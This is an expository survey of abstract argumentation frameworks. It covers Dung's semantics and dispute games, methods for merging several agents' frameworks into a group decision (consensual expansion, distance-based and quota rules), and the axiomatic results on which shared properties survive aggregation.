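# Collective argumentation frameworks for groups of agents

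## Arguments, attacks and the two-party dispute

An argumentation framework is a mathematical model of a debate. It consists of a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which, and comes with rules for working out which arguments survive the attacks. Researchers in artificial intelligence and logic use it to study how people or programs can draw conclusions from incomplete or contradictory information. Collective argumentation deals with groups of agents, which may be people or programs. The agents want a joint answer even though they disagree about the arguments, the attacks or what follows from them.

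Phan Minh Dung introduced the standard version of the model in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which aimed to give an exact account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. Nonmonotonic reasoning is reasoning whose conclusions may have to be withdrawn when new information comes in. The survey *Collective argumentation* estimates that several thousand papers have followed. A fraction of them concern groups.

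### Dung's framework

In Dung's first example, two people whose countries are at war argue over who is to blame for blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate because the other government does not recognise it. The second answers that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either. At this point each has blamed the other in the same way, and neither has won. Then the first speaker adds that the other government is a terrorist government. If so, the first speaker's government had good reason not to recognise it, and the second speaker's reply no longer answers his argument.

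If we call the first speaker's two arguments i1 and i2 and the reply a, then i1 and a attack each other, i2 attacks a, and nothing attacks i2. Formally, the framework is a pair consisting of a set of arguments and a set of ordered pairs (X, Y), each of which means that X attacks Y. It can be drawn as points with arrows between them, and X→Y is the usual shorthand for an attack. Dung treats arguments as points with no inner structure, leaving out what they are about and why one counts against another. This simplicity is limiting, and Chen and Endriss, in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, report a broad consensus that the model can capture only the high-level features of a debate.

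A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by at least one member of the set. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. In the quarrel, {i2} is admissible because i2 has no attackers. {i1} is admissible because i1 attacks its only attacker, a. {i1, i2} is also admissible. {a} is not, because i2 attacks a and a does not attack i2. The empty set is always admissible because it has no members.

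An admissible set is a position a debater could hold without contradicting himself or leaving an objection unanswered. A framework can have many admissible sets, so Dung gives several rules of acceptance, known as semantics, which differ in how much they require of a set. A set that satisfies one of these rules is called an extension.

- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
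- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot grow and stay admissible.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

The only complete extension in the quarrel is {i1, i2}, which is also the grounded, preferred and stable extension. {i1} is not complete because it defends i2 without containing it (any set defends an argument that has no attackers).

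The rules give different results in a standard example called the Nixon diamond. In one argument, Nixon is not a pacifist because he is a Republican; in the other, he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker. The two arguments attack each other. Each defends itself, so each forms a preferred extension on its own, and both extensions are stable. The empty set is also a complete extension because it defends neither argument, and it is the grounded extension because it is the smallest complete one. A reasoner who follows the grounded semantics therefore concludes nothing about whether Nixon is a pacifist. Dung calls the grounded semantics sceptical and the preferred semantics credulous.

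Every stable extension is preferred, every preferred extension is complete, and the grounded extension lies inside every complete one. Each framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, though either may be empty. A framework may have no stable extension, and a single argument that attacks itself can be enough to cause this. Dung disagreed with the many people in his field who took the lack of a stable extension as a sign that the problem had been described incorrectly. In his counterexample, the arguments are possible marriages, and one couple attacks another if they share a member who would rather be in the first. Suppose that the first of three people loves the second, the second loves the third, and the third loves the first. Whichever two pair off, one of them would rather be with the third person, so the framework correctly has no stable extension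 because the situation has no settled outcome.

A second notation, the labelling, carries more detail than a bare set. Modgil and Caminada, in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, define it as a function that gives every argument one of three labels. An argument may be *in* only if all its attackers are *out*, *out* only if at least one attacker is *in*, and *undecided* only if no attacker is *in* and at least one is *undecided*. Labellings that obey all three conditions correspond one to one with the complete extensions. The *in* arguments form the extension, the arguments they attack are *out*, and the rest are *undecided*. Labellings thus distinguish defeated arguments from unresolved ones, which matters for a group because an agent who rejects an argument and an agent who has no view of it cast different votes.

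A five-argument framework illustrates how the semantics differ. Let a and b attack each other, let b attack c, and let c, d and e form a cycle of attacks, c→d→e→c. The framework has three complete labellings, the same three that Modgil and Caminada list for their own example. The first leaves everything undecided and is the grounded labelling. The second makes a in and b out and leaves c, d and e undecided. It is preferred, since no more arguments can be in, but it is not stable. In the third, b is in, which puts a and c out and breaks the cycle, so d is in and e is out. This labelling is both preferred and stable.

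### Computing the grounded extension

Of the four kinds of extension, the grounded one is the easiest to compute. Write F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends. Start from the empty set, apply F, apply F again to the result, and go on until the set stops changing. The first round collects the arguments without attackers. Each later round adds those whose attackers have all met an answer from the set so far. For the quarrel the rounds run as follows:

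1. F(∅) = {i2}, since only i2 has no attacker.
2. F({i2}) = {i1, i2}, since i2 attacks a, the only attacker of i1.
3. F({i1, i2}) = {i1, i2}. Nothing changes, and this is the grounded extension.

The same computation is simpler to describe with labels. Each round labels *in* every argument whose attackers are all *out*, including any argument with no attackers, and then labels *out* every argument that an *in* argument attacks. When a round changes nothing, the remaining arguments are *undecided*. Modgil and Caminada run this on a framework in which a attacks b, b attacks c, and d and e attack each other. The first round labels a *in* and b *out*, the second labels c *in*, and the third changes nothing, so d and e are *undecided*. *Winning by Numbers* uses a link between argumentation and combinatorial games to show that the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

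If a finite framework has no cycle of attacks, it has only one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable, so the choice among these semantics makes no difference. Dung proved this for what he calls well-founded frameworks, those without an endless chain of arguments in which each attacks the one before. With finitely many arguments, this is the same as having no cycles. For the proof, suppose some argument X is neither in the grounded extension nor attacked by it. The grounded extension contains every argument it defends, so X must have an attacker Y that the grounded extension does not attack. Y is not in the grounded extension either, because the extension does not attack X. The same reasoning applies to Y and then to its attacker, and so on without end. In a finite framework, such a chain must return to an earlier argument and form a cycle. Without cycles, the grounded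 extension therefore attacks every argument outside it, which makes it stable. Every complete extension contains the grounded extension, and adding any other argument to it would create a conflict, so there is no other complete extension.

A framework with only one complete extension can still contain a cycle. In the quarrel, i1 and a attack each other, but there is only one complete extension because i2, which is unattacked, also attacks a.

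### The dispute game

The saying about the last word suggests another way to reach the same result, through a dispute between two players. *Strong admissibility revisited* sets out the rules of the Standard Grounded Game, in which a proponent and an opponent can both see the whole framework. The proponent opens with the argument under test. The players then alternate, and each must play an argument that attacks the one just played. The opponent may repeat an argument within a dispute, but the proponent may not. A player who has no legal move loses.

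When i1 is tested in the quarrel example, the proponent plays i1, and the opponent's only possible reply is a. Both i1 and i2 attack a, but the proponent has already used i1 and so plays i2. Nothing attacks i2, so the opponent cannot reply and the proponent wins. If a is tested instead, the proponent plays a, the opponent plays i2, and the proponent loses because nothing attacks i2.

Winning one dispute does not settle an argument's status, because the opponent may have played badly. Suppose X has two attackers, Y and Z, that W attacks Y, and that nothing attacks Z. The opponent loses by playing Y but wins by playing Z. The proponent therefore needs a winning strategy, a plan that includes a reply to every attack the opponent could make at any turn and ends each line of play with a move by the proponent. The strategy can be drawn as a tree in which each branch is a dispute. If an argument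 a has the attackers b and c, d attacks b and e attacks c, then the strategy for a consists of two disputes, a–b–d and a–c–e, and the proponent must be able to win both.

An argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it. If the step-by-step computation adds an argument to the extension in round five, each of its attackers is attacked by an argument added in round four or earlier. A proponent who always answers with an argument from an earlier round therefore never repeats one, and ends at an argument from round one, which nothing attacks. Conversely, the proponent's last moves in a winning strategy are arguments without attackers, so they belong to the grounded extension. The proponent's moves just before them also belong to it, because the extension attacks all of their attackers. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the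 opening one.

The ban on repetition keeps the game finite, and it also affects who wins. In the Nixon diamond, the proponent opens with one argument, the opponent plays the other, and the proponent's only reply would be to repeat the opening move. The ban makes this a loss, which matches the empty grounded extension, since an argument may not serve as its own defence. If the ban applies to the opponent instead, the proponent can repeat the opening move, the opponent cannot repeat the reply, and the proponent wins. Modgil and Caminada show that a game with the ban on the opponent, in which the proponent also may not play arguments that conflict with one another, tests whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension. The sceptical and credulous semantics differ largely in which player loses when both can only repeat themselves.

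In the standard game, different branches can repeat one another, and the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of in and out labels needed for the proof. *Strong admissibility revisited* compares it with a later rival, the Grounded Discussion Game, in which the number of steps grows only linearly. Here the proponent claims that an argument has to be the case, and the opponent objects that some attacker can be the case. The opponent can also concede an argument or retract an objection. In the quarrel, the proponent claims i1, the opponent raises a, and the proponent claims i2. The opponent must then concede i2, retract a and concede i1, in that order. Bowers, Caminada and colleagues (2026), in *ABDA-NL*, use this game in a web tool that explains conclusions in plain English. Their main demonstration is Popov v. Hayashi, a lawsuit over the ownership of a baseball, which they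 encode as 77 arguments and 24 attacks. A user who asks why the tool accepts a conclusion can open the opponent's challenges and the proponent's replies one by one. A language model helps with the wording and with drafting new rules, while a conventional program decides which arguments stand.

### A third agent

The proponent and opponent in a dispute game are roles, and the players need not disagree. The opponent's task is to try every attack in the framework, and one person or program can play both sides. Both roles use the same framework, with the same attacks. Agents in a group, however, may disagree about the framework itself. One agent may think that an argument attacks another, while a second agent thinks it does not. An agent may also overlook an attack because it rests on a value that she thinks pointless, a case that *Collective argumentation* mentions. Each agent then has her own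 framework with its own extensions, and Dung's theory has no method for getting from several frameworks to one group decision. The survey divides the problem into what to aggregate and how to aggregate it.

Voting on the accepted arguments and voting on the attacks sometimes give the same result. In the survey's example, three agents consider the arguments a, b and c. The first holds that a attacks b and b attacks c, the second holds only that a attacks b, and the third only that b attacks c. Their grounded extensions are {a, c}, {a, c} and {a, b}. A majority vote on the accepted arguments gives {a, c}. A majority vote on the attacks gives a→b→c, whose grounded extension is also {a, c}.

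A small change to the agents' opinions destroys this harmony. Let there be three arguments, A, B and C, and let each agent hold two attacks:

| | Attacks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A→B, B→C | in | out | in |
| Agent 2 | B→C, C→A | in | in | out |
| Agent 3 | C→A, A→B | out | in | in |
| Majority vote on attacks | A→B, B→C, C→A | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Majority vote on verdicts | none | in | in | in |

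Each agent's framework is a chain without a cycle, so each agent has a single verdict whatever the semantics. Agent 1 accepts {A, C}, agent 2 accepts {A, B} and agent 3 accepts {B, C}. When the group votes on the attacks, each of the three has two supporters and passes, and together they form a cycle. The grounded extension of a three-cycle is empty, because its computation starts from unattacked arguments and there are none. Switching to another semantics does not help, because no complete extension contains any of the three arguments. As Chen and Endriss explain for cycles of this kind, in a set with two of the arguments one attacks the other, and a set with only one cannot defend it.

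If the group votes on verdicts instead, A, B and C each have two supporters, so the group accepts all three. Yet every agent believes that some of these arguments attack others, and for any two of them, two of the three agents believe that one attacks the other. The other vote leads the group to accept none of the arguments. Neither result matches any agent's view, since every agent accepts exactly two.

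Voting theorists have long known this pattern. If three voters rank three candidates X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then a majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. This is the Condorcet paradox. Chen and Endriss point out the connection in a similar example, which has a fourth argument that all the agents accept and that survives the vote on attacks.

Other procedures share this problem with majority voting because the example is symmetrical. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A turns agent 1's framework into agent 2's, agent 2's into agent 3's, and agent 3's into agent 1's. Any procedure that treats the agents alike and the arguments alike, and that returns a single verdict, must therefore give A, B and C the same label. If all three are in, the group contradicts itself. If all three are out, the group accepts no argument that defeats them, so the only label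 left is undecided. A group that wants a more definite outcome must allow several results, give some agent or argument an advantage, or let the agents keep talking until their opinions change.

Researchers have taken five main approaches to the problem, which differ in when they combine the agents' opinions. The first merges the agents' attack relations and evaluates the result. Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues proposed it in *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems* because they found voting on extensions inadequate. The second starts from a framework that all the agents share and pools their labellings of it, as in the work of Caminada and Pigozzi, who wanted the group's verdict to be as consistent as each member's. In the third, people vote on the arguments and the votes affect the evaluation. Leite and Martins developed this idea for debates on social networks in *Social Abstract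 Argumentation*. In the fourth, the agents argue under a protocol, adding arguments and attacks to a common board until nobody wishes to make another move. The fifth includes the agents in the framework, so that it also records who holds what or who could act with whom. Dung's own paper is a forerunner of this approach, since it treats the ways of sharing out the winnings of an n-person game as arguments that attack one another.

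## Merging the agents' frameworks into one

Coste-Marquis and colleagues give two reasons for merging the agents' frameworks before working out which arguments the group accepts. A vote on extensions counts the agents' verdicts and discards the attacks that produced them, which may be just what the group needs. Such a vote also assumes that all the agents know the same arguments, and often they do not. Their example has three agents:

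- Agent 1 knows a, b, e and f. She holds that a and b attack each other and that e attacks f.
- Agent 2 knows b, c, d, e and f. She holds that b attacks c, c attacks d and f attacks e.
- Agent 3 knows only e and f. She holds that e attacks f.

Agent 2 rejects c because b attacks it and she knows of no argument against b. The other two agents do not know of c. No agent's extension contains c, so no method of voting on extensions can lead the group to accept it. But agent 1 knows an argument, a, that attacks b, so together the agents have a defence of c that none of them has alone.

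The simplest way to pool the agents' knowledge is the union, which puts every argument and every attack into one framework. *Collective argumentation* describes work by Gabbay that considers this kind of merging. Coste-Marquis and colleagues reject it because of arguments like e and f. Agents 1 and 3 know both arguments and hold that f does not attack e, but the union includes that attack because agent 2 believes in it. It would do so even if 999 agents agreed with agent 1 and only one agreed with agent 2. An agent who knows two arguments and records no attack between them believes there is none, so a merging method has to distinguish her from an agent who has never considered the matter.

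### Partial frameworks and consensual expansion

A partial framework makes this distinction by sorting every ordered pair of arguments into one of three relations: attack, non-attack or ignorance, which means that the agent does not know whether the attack exists. Resolving every unknown pair as an attack or a non-attack gives an ordinary framework, called a completion, so a partial framework with k unknown pairs has 2^k completions. Researchers still study this structure, now usually under the name "incomplete argumentation framework". *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) allows arguments as well as attacks to be uncertain. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) covers versions in which uncertain attacks depend on one another, which rules out some completions.

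Merging begins by expanding each agent's framework until it covers every argument that anyone in the group knows. The agent keeps her existing opinions and needs a policy for unfamiliar arguments. She could reject them all, accept them all, or plead ignorance. Coste-Marquis and colleagues concentrate on a policy they call consensual expansion, which treats each ordered pair (x, y) as follows:

1. If the agent knows both x and y, her own opinion stands.
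2. If she does not, and all the agents who know both agree, she adopts their opinion.
3. If those agents disagree, she records ignorance.
4. If nobody knows both x and y, she records a non-attack.

For a given agent, let R be her attacks, N her non-attacks, and C the set of pairs that some agent counts as an attack and another as a non-attack. Her expanded attack relation consists of R and the other agents' attacks that are in neither C nor N. Her ignorance relation consists of the pairs in C that are in neither R nor N. All other pairs are non-attacks.

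The policy suits agents who trust one another enough to believe what nobody disputes. In step 4, they must also accept something nobody has checked. No agent in the example knows both a and c, so all three conclude that neither attacks the other. If a did attack c, the case for c would fail.

After expansion, the three agents agree that a and b attack each other, that b attacks c and that c attacks d. They still disagree about e and f, and merging by total distance, explained below, settles this by majority. The merged framework has the preferred extensions {a, c, e} and {b, d, e}, so a credulous reasoner can now accept c, but a sceptical one cannot because the grounded extension is just {e}.

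### Choosing the closest frameworks

The next step is to find the ordinary frameworks closest to the agents' expanded ones. The edit distance between two frameworks is a sum over all ordered pairs of arguments. A pair adds 0 if both frameworks put it in the same relation, 1 if one has an attack where the other has a non-attack, and 0.5 if exactly one of them records ignorance. Ordinary frameworks record no ignorance, so a pair about which an agent is ignorant adds 0.5 to her distance from every candidate, and in effect she abstains on it.

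In a small example, agents 1 and 2 know the arguments a, b and c, and agent 3 knows only a and d. Agent 1 holds that a attacks b and c, agent 2 that a attacks only c, and agent 3 that a attacks d. Nobody disputes a→c or a→d, so everyone adopts both. Agents 1 and 2 disagree about a→b, and agent 3, who does not know b, marks that attack as unknown. The candidate framework with a→b is at distances 0, 1 and 0.5 from the three agents, and the one without it is at distances 1, 0 and 0.5. The totals are equal, so the merging returns both frameworks. The group accepts {a} in the first and {a, b} in the second. If agent 3 had instead assumed that nothing attacks an argument new to her, the total distance would have favoured dropping a→b. How an agent treats an argument she does not know can therefore affect whether the group accepts it.

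The agents' distances have to be combined into one score. Coste-Marquis and colleagues consider the sum, the maximum and the leximax, which compares the largest distances first and breaks ties by the next largest, and so on. These can disagree, as in an example with four agents:

- Agent 1 knows a and b, which attack each other.
- Agent 2 knows b, c and d, with b→c and c→d.
- Agent 3 knows a, b and d, with a→b and a→d.
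- Agent 4 knows a, b and d, with b→a and b→d.

Every closest framework contains b→c and c→d, which nobody disputes. Three candidates for the rest matter:

| Further attacks | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a→b, b→a | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 6.5 | 2 |
| a→b, b→a, a→d | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| b→a, a→d | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 2 |

The sum selects the top two rows, even though the second leaves agent 4 far from the result. The maximum selects the top and bottom rows. Leximax selects only the top row, because its sorted distances (2, 2, 1.5, 1) are lexicographically smaller than the bottom row's (2, 2, 2, 1.5).

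When all the agents know the same arguments, the sum amounts to a majority vote on each attack, because the total distance splits into separate totals for each pair of arguments. Including an attack adds one to the total for every agent who denies it, and omitting it adds one for every agent who holds it. A tied vote produces some frameworks with the attack and some without it. The maximum does not split up in this way, because an agent's disagreement with the merged framework on one pair affects how much she can disagree on another without raising the maximum.

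Merging can produce several frameworks, so the group needs a rule for deciding which sets of arguments it accepts. Coste-Marquis and colleagues offer three. A set of arguments is sceptically acceptable to the group if every merged framework has an extension that includes it, credulously acceptable if at least one does, and acceptable by majority if at least half do. Both frameworks that the sum selects have the preferred extensions {a, c} and {b, d}, so the three rules agree. Under the maximum, the framework in the bottom row has only the preferred extension {b, d}, because nothing attacks b. The set {a, c} is then acceptable credulously and by majority, but not sceptically.

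Merging can also overturn a verdict that all the agents share. Suppose two agents accept a. Agent 1 knows that b attacks a and that c attacks b. Agent 2 knows that d attacks a and that e attacks d. Agent 1 thinks that c attacks e, while agent 2 thinks that e attacks c. The union includes both attacks, so a belongs to no preferred extension. The maximum returns the union and a framework in which neither c nor e attacks the other, and a survives in the latter. Coste-Marquis and colleagues count this in favour of merging. The advantage is doubtful, because neither agent holds the framework in which a survives. Once agent 1 learns of d, she has to reject a, because in her view c defeats e and so a has no defence against d. Agent 2 likewise has to reject a on learning of b.

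### Quota rules

If the agents already know the same arguments, their frameworks can be merged without expansion or distances. A quota rule keeps an attack if at least q of the n agents hold it. The union has q = 1, unanimity has q = n, and majority takes the smallest q greater than n/2. *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017) studies which properties shared by the agents' frameworks survive such aggregation.

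None of these rules resolves the example in which each of three agents holds a different two of the attacks A→B, B→C and C→A. The union keeps the whole cycle, as the majority vote did, so the group accepts no arguments. Unanimity keeps no attacks, so the group accepts A, B and C together, as it did when it voted on verdicts.

Distance-based merging gives the cycle again. The cycle is one edit away from each agent's framework, for a sum of 3 and a maximum of 1. Each agent's framework is two edits away from each of the others, for a sum of 4 and a maximum of 2. Every other framework does worse than the cycle under the sum, the maximum and leximax, so all three return only the cycle.

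Coste-Marquis and colleagues suggest that a group could limit the candidates, for instance to frameworks without cycles, each of which has a single extension that is easy to compute. Under the sum or leximax, the three agents' own frameworks then tie for first place. Each argument is accepted in two of the three frameworks, and so is acceptable by majority, but no two arguments are accepted together in more than one. A vote on verdicts also led the group to accept each of the three arguments without being able to combine them.

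### Testing the operators against a list of properties

In *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic compared six merging operators for agents who share the same arguments. The paper extends their 2015 conference paper of the same name. They took most of the properties they tested from Dunne, Marquis and Wooldridge, who had adapted them from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

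Two of the operators are distance-based merging with the sum and with leximax. A third, the qualified voting of Tohmé, Bodanza and Simari, keeps an attack only if it has more supporters than the reverse attack, more than the view that neither argument attacks the other, and the support of everyone in a chosen subgroup. The paper's own three operators weight each attack by the number of agents who hold it and return extensions instead of a framework. The first uses all the attacks and selects the extensions that fare best when their attacks on one another are weighed. The second also avoids empty results by deleting the set of attacks with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves a non-empty extension. The last works like the second but starts only from attacks with majority support.

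Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic consider seven properties the most desirable for methods that work on attacks. A dash means that the property does not apply because the operator does not return attacks.

| Property | Sum | Leximax | Qualified voting | Weighted, all attacks | Weighted, all attacks, never empty | Weighted, majority attacks, never empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order of the agents does not matter | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
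| An attack that all agents hold survives | yes | yes | no | – | – | – |
| An attack that a majority holds survives | yes | no | no | – | – | – |
| No attack appears that no agent holds | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Identical frameworks merge into the same framework | yes | yes | no | – | – | – |
| More support never removes an attack | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| If every agent's framework has a non-empty extension, so does the result | no | no | grounded only | no | yes | yes |

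The sum fails only on the last row, where the counterexample is a three-agent cycle of the kind just described. Leximax also fails on majorities because it selects compromises. If one agent holds a→b and two hold b→a, the majority's framework is two edits away from the first agent's. A framework with both attacks, or with neither, is one edit away from every agent's, so leximax returns those two.

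Qualified voting avoids the cycle by favouring some agents. If the chosen subgroup consists of agents 1 and 2, only B→C has the support of both, so the group accepts A and B, which is agent 2's verdict. The operators that avoid empty results delete one attack from the cycle. All three attacks weigh the same, so there are three possible extensions, {A, C}, {A, B} and {B, C}. Weighing the attacks between these extensions does not settle which to choose, because {A, C} beats {A, B}, which beats {B, C}, which beats {A, C}. The weighted operators have another defect under the preferred semantics. When several agents hold identical frameworks with two extensions, the selection step can discard one of the extensions, so the group's result differs from its members' even though they all agree.

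All six operators fail the properties requiring that the result preserve any verdict shared by all or a majority of the agents, and that it contain no verdict that no agent holds. Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic think these properties are too strong. In their example, three agents agree that b attacks a. Each also holds one attack on b that the other two deny: c→b for the first agent, d→b for the second and e→b for the third. All three accept {a, c, d, e}. A majority vote on attacks keeps only b→a, so the group accepts {b, c, d, e} and rejects a, which every agent accepted. They defend this result on the ground that two of the three agents consider each attack on b a mistake. If 100 agents each held a different attack on b, 99 would reject each one.

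This reply is convincing if the group wants reasons its members share, but much less so if it wants a decision they can tolerate. The paper concludes that no existing operator is fully satisfactory and that some of the properties are too demanding. It also proposes separate lists of properties for methods that put attacks first and those that put extensions first.

### Merging through extensions

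Delobelle, Haret and colleagues took the second of these options in *Merging of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2016). They consider cases where the course of each group's debate matters less than its outcome, such as when several expert groups each deliver a set of accepted arguments. Their operators first choose the group's extensions and then build frameworks to fit them.

They adapted nine postulates from research on merging sets of logical beliefs. The chosen extensions must satisfy a given constraint, such as a law the outcome must respect. If the agents share extensions that satisfy the constraint, the result must be exactly those extensions. A fairness postulate applies when two agents are merged and all their extensions satisfy the constraint. If the result includes an extension of one agent, it must also include an extension of the other. Further postulates require that when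 two groups reach overlapping results, the combined group chooses exactly the overlap.

One family of operators that satisfies all nine defines the distance between two sets as the number of arguments on which they differ. A candidate's distance from an agent is its distance from her nearest extension. In the paper's example, agent 1 has the stable extensions {a1, a3, a4} and {a2, a3, a4}, agent 2 has {a2, a4} and agent 3 has {a1, a2, a4}. The constraint requires the group to accept a2, a4 and at least one of a1 and a3.

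| Candidate | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, a2, a3, a4} | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| {a2, a3, a4} | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| {a1, a2, a4} | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The two candidates with three arguments tie, so the operator must build frameworks that together have exactly these extensions. If it prioritizes closeness to the agents' attacks, it returns two frameworks, one for each extension, with an average total distance of 6 from the agents' frameworks. If it prioritizes returning as few frameworks as possible, it returns a single framework that has both extensions and a total distance of 11.

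Merging cannot always produce a single framework. Suppose one agent accepts {a} and the other {a, b}, and the constraint is that the group accept a. The fairness postulate then requires both {a} and {a, b} as extensions. A framework has only one grounded extension, and no preferred or stable extension can contain another, so no single framework can have both under any of these semantics. Delobelle, Haret and colleagues give a similar proof for complete extensions. A group that requires this kind of fairness must therefore be willing to accept several frameworks as the result.

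In the example with three objections to b, these operators keep the shared extension {a, c, d, e}, as the postulates require. Unlike majority voting on attacks, however, they can drop an attack that every agent holds. They do no better on the cycle. The set {A, B, C} differs from each agent's extension by one argument, for a sum of 3, while any agent's own extension has a sum of 4. Without a constraint, the operator therefore accepts all three arguments and builds a framework with no attacks. If a constraint rules out accepting all three together, the three agents' extensions tie.

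### Supports and strengths

Recent work merges richer frameworks, in which arguments have numerical strengths and can support as well as attack one another. Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, use them to look for peace agreements that people on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict could accept. Each citizen's framework contains arguments representing every possible agreement and every clause, along with her reasons for or against the clauses. A clause she endorses supports the agreements that include it and attacks those that leave it out. A clause she opposes does the reverse. Each agreement starts at a neutral strength of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which supports raise and attacks lower.

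Cavatorta and Rago give the example of an agreement with two possible clauses, a freeze on settlement building and Palestinian recognition of Israel. A hypothetical Israeli citizen endorses only recognition, and a hypothetical Palestinian citizen endorses only the freeze. Each ranks the agreement with just her own clause first and the one with just the other's clause last. But they both rank the agreement with the two clauses second, above the status quo, because each feels more strongly about the clause she wants than about the one she opposes. A vote on each clause would be tied one to one and would not show that they both prefer the full agreement to the status quo. Cavatorta and Rago then merge the citizens' frameworks into one that indicates which agreements both sides could accept, and report preliminary experiments with survey data.

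*MArgE* (2025) applies the same kind of framework to fact-checking. Several language models each build a tree of arguments for and against a claim, and the method combines the trees to judge whether the claim is true.

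## What voting on each attack can preserve

Agents who disagree about individual attacks may still all accept the same argument or all hold frameworks without cycles. A group that merges its frameworks would want to keep this agreement, but majority voting can lose it, for instance by turning three chains of attacks into a cycle. In 2019, Chen and Endriss worked out how far this failure extends when a group decides on each attack separately. They assume that all the agents know the same finite set of arguments and that no argument attacks itself. A rule preserves a property if the merged framework has it whenever every agent's framework has it. Social choice theorists call this collective rationality.

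### Six requirements

An aggregation rule takes a profile, which is the list of attack relations that the agents submit, and returns one attack relation for the group. Chen and Endriss adapt six requirements, or axioms, from social choice theory. Four of them match properties that Delobelle and colleagues tested on merging operators: anonymity (the order of the agents does not matter), monotonicity (more support never removes an attack), unanimity (an attack that all agents hold survives) and groundedness (no attack appears that no agent holds). The remaining two are:

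- **Neutrality:** if two attacks have the same supporters, the group keeps both or neither.
- **Independence:** whether the group keeps an attack depends only on which agents hold that attack.

Groundedness is a property of rules for merging argumentation frameworks and is unrelated to the grounded extension, which is a set of accepted arguments.

Quota rules, which keep an attack when at least q of the n agents support it, are the only rules that meet all six requirements. Endriss and Grandi give the reasoning in *Graph Aggregation* (2016), a general study of how to combine several graphs into one. An independent rule uses only the set of agents who hold an attack to decide whether to keep it, and under anonymity only the size of that set matters. By monotonicity, if some number of supporters is enough, any larger number is too, so there is a threshold. Neutrality makes the threshold the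 same for every attack. Unanimity excludes a threshold of n + 1, which would keep no attacks, and groundedness excludes a threshold of 0, which would keep all of them.

Dropping anonymity allows more rules. An oligarchic rule keeps exactly the attacks that every member of a chosen subgroup holds. If the subgroup has only one member, the rule is a dictatorship and copies her framework. An agent has a veto if the result never contains an attack that she denies, so every member of an oligarchic rule's subgroup has a veto. All agents have a veto under the unanimity rule, but none does under any lower quota.

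### Which agreements survive

Chen and Endriss consider Dung's four semantics and two later ones. A semi-stable extension is a complete extension whose set of undecided arguments is minimal under set inclusion. The ideal extension is the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. The table gives their results. "Nomination rule" is another name for the union, which is the quota rule with q = 1.

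| What all the agents' frameworks share | Rules that preserve it | Requirements assumed | Size of the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set is conflict-free | Every grounded rule | None | Any |
| A set is admissible | Only the nomination rule | All except neutrality | At least 4 arguments |
| A set is a stable extension | The nomination rule, possibly others | None | Any |
| The grounded extension is not empty | Only rules that give some agent a veto | Neutrality, independence | At least as many arguments as agents |
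| There are no cycles | Only rules that give some agent a veto | Neutrality, independence | At least as many arguments as agents |
| An argument is acceptable, under any of the six semantics | Only dictatorships | Unanimity, groundedness, independence | At least 4 arguments |
| A set is the grounded or the ideal extension | Only dictatorships | Unanimity, groundedness, independence | At least 4 arguments |
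| A set is a complete, preferred or semi-stable extension | Only dictatorships | Unanimity, groundedness, independence | At least 5 arguments |
| The ideal extension is not empty | Only dictatorships | Unanimity, groundedness, independence | At least 4 arguments |
| Every preferred extension is stable (coherence) | Only dictatorships | Unanimity, groundedness, independence | At least 4 arguments |

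If a set of arguments is conflict-free for every agent, it stays conflict-free under any grounded rule, because such a rule accepts an attack only if at least one agent does.

The nomination rule preserves admissibility for a similar reason. Suppose every agent considers a set admissible and the merged framework contains an attack on a member of that set. Some agent holds that attack, and since she considers the set admissible, she also holds a counterattack from one of its members. The nomination rule keeps the counterattack too. The same reasoning works for stable extensions.

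With a higher quota, an attack can pass while the answers to it fail, as happened with the three agents who each held a different objection to b. Chen and Endriss use the same kind of example to rule out every quota q above one. Suppose q − 1 agents think B answers an attack on A, one more agent thinks C does, and the rest see no attack. The attack has q supporters and passes, but neither answer reaches the quota, so the set {A, B, C} is not admissible for the group, although every agent considered it admissible.

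The nomination rule therefore preserves a set of arguments that the agents jointly regard as defensible, but it does not always preserve a single argument that they accept for different reasons. Suppose one agent holds D→B and B→C, and another holds D→B and C→D. Both accept C, the first because D defeats C's attacker and the second because it thinks nothing attacks C. The nomination rule keeps all three attacks, which form a cycle, so the group no longer accepts C.

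### Why preserving a shared argument takes a dictator

Majority voting can also lose C when there are three agents:

| | Attacks | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | D→B, B→C | A, C, D |
| Agent 2 | D→B, B→C, C→D, A→B | A, C |
| Agent 3 | D→B, C→D | A, B, C |
| Majority vote on attacks | D→B, B→C, C→D | A |

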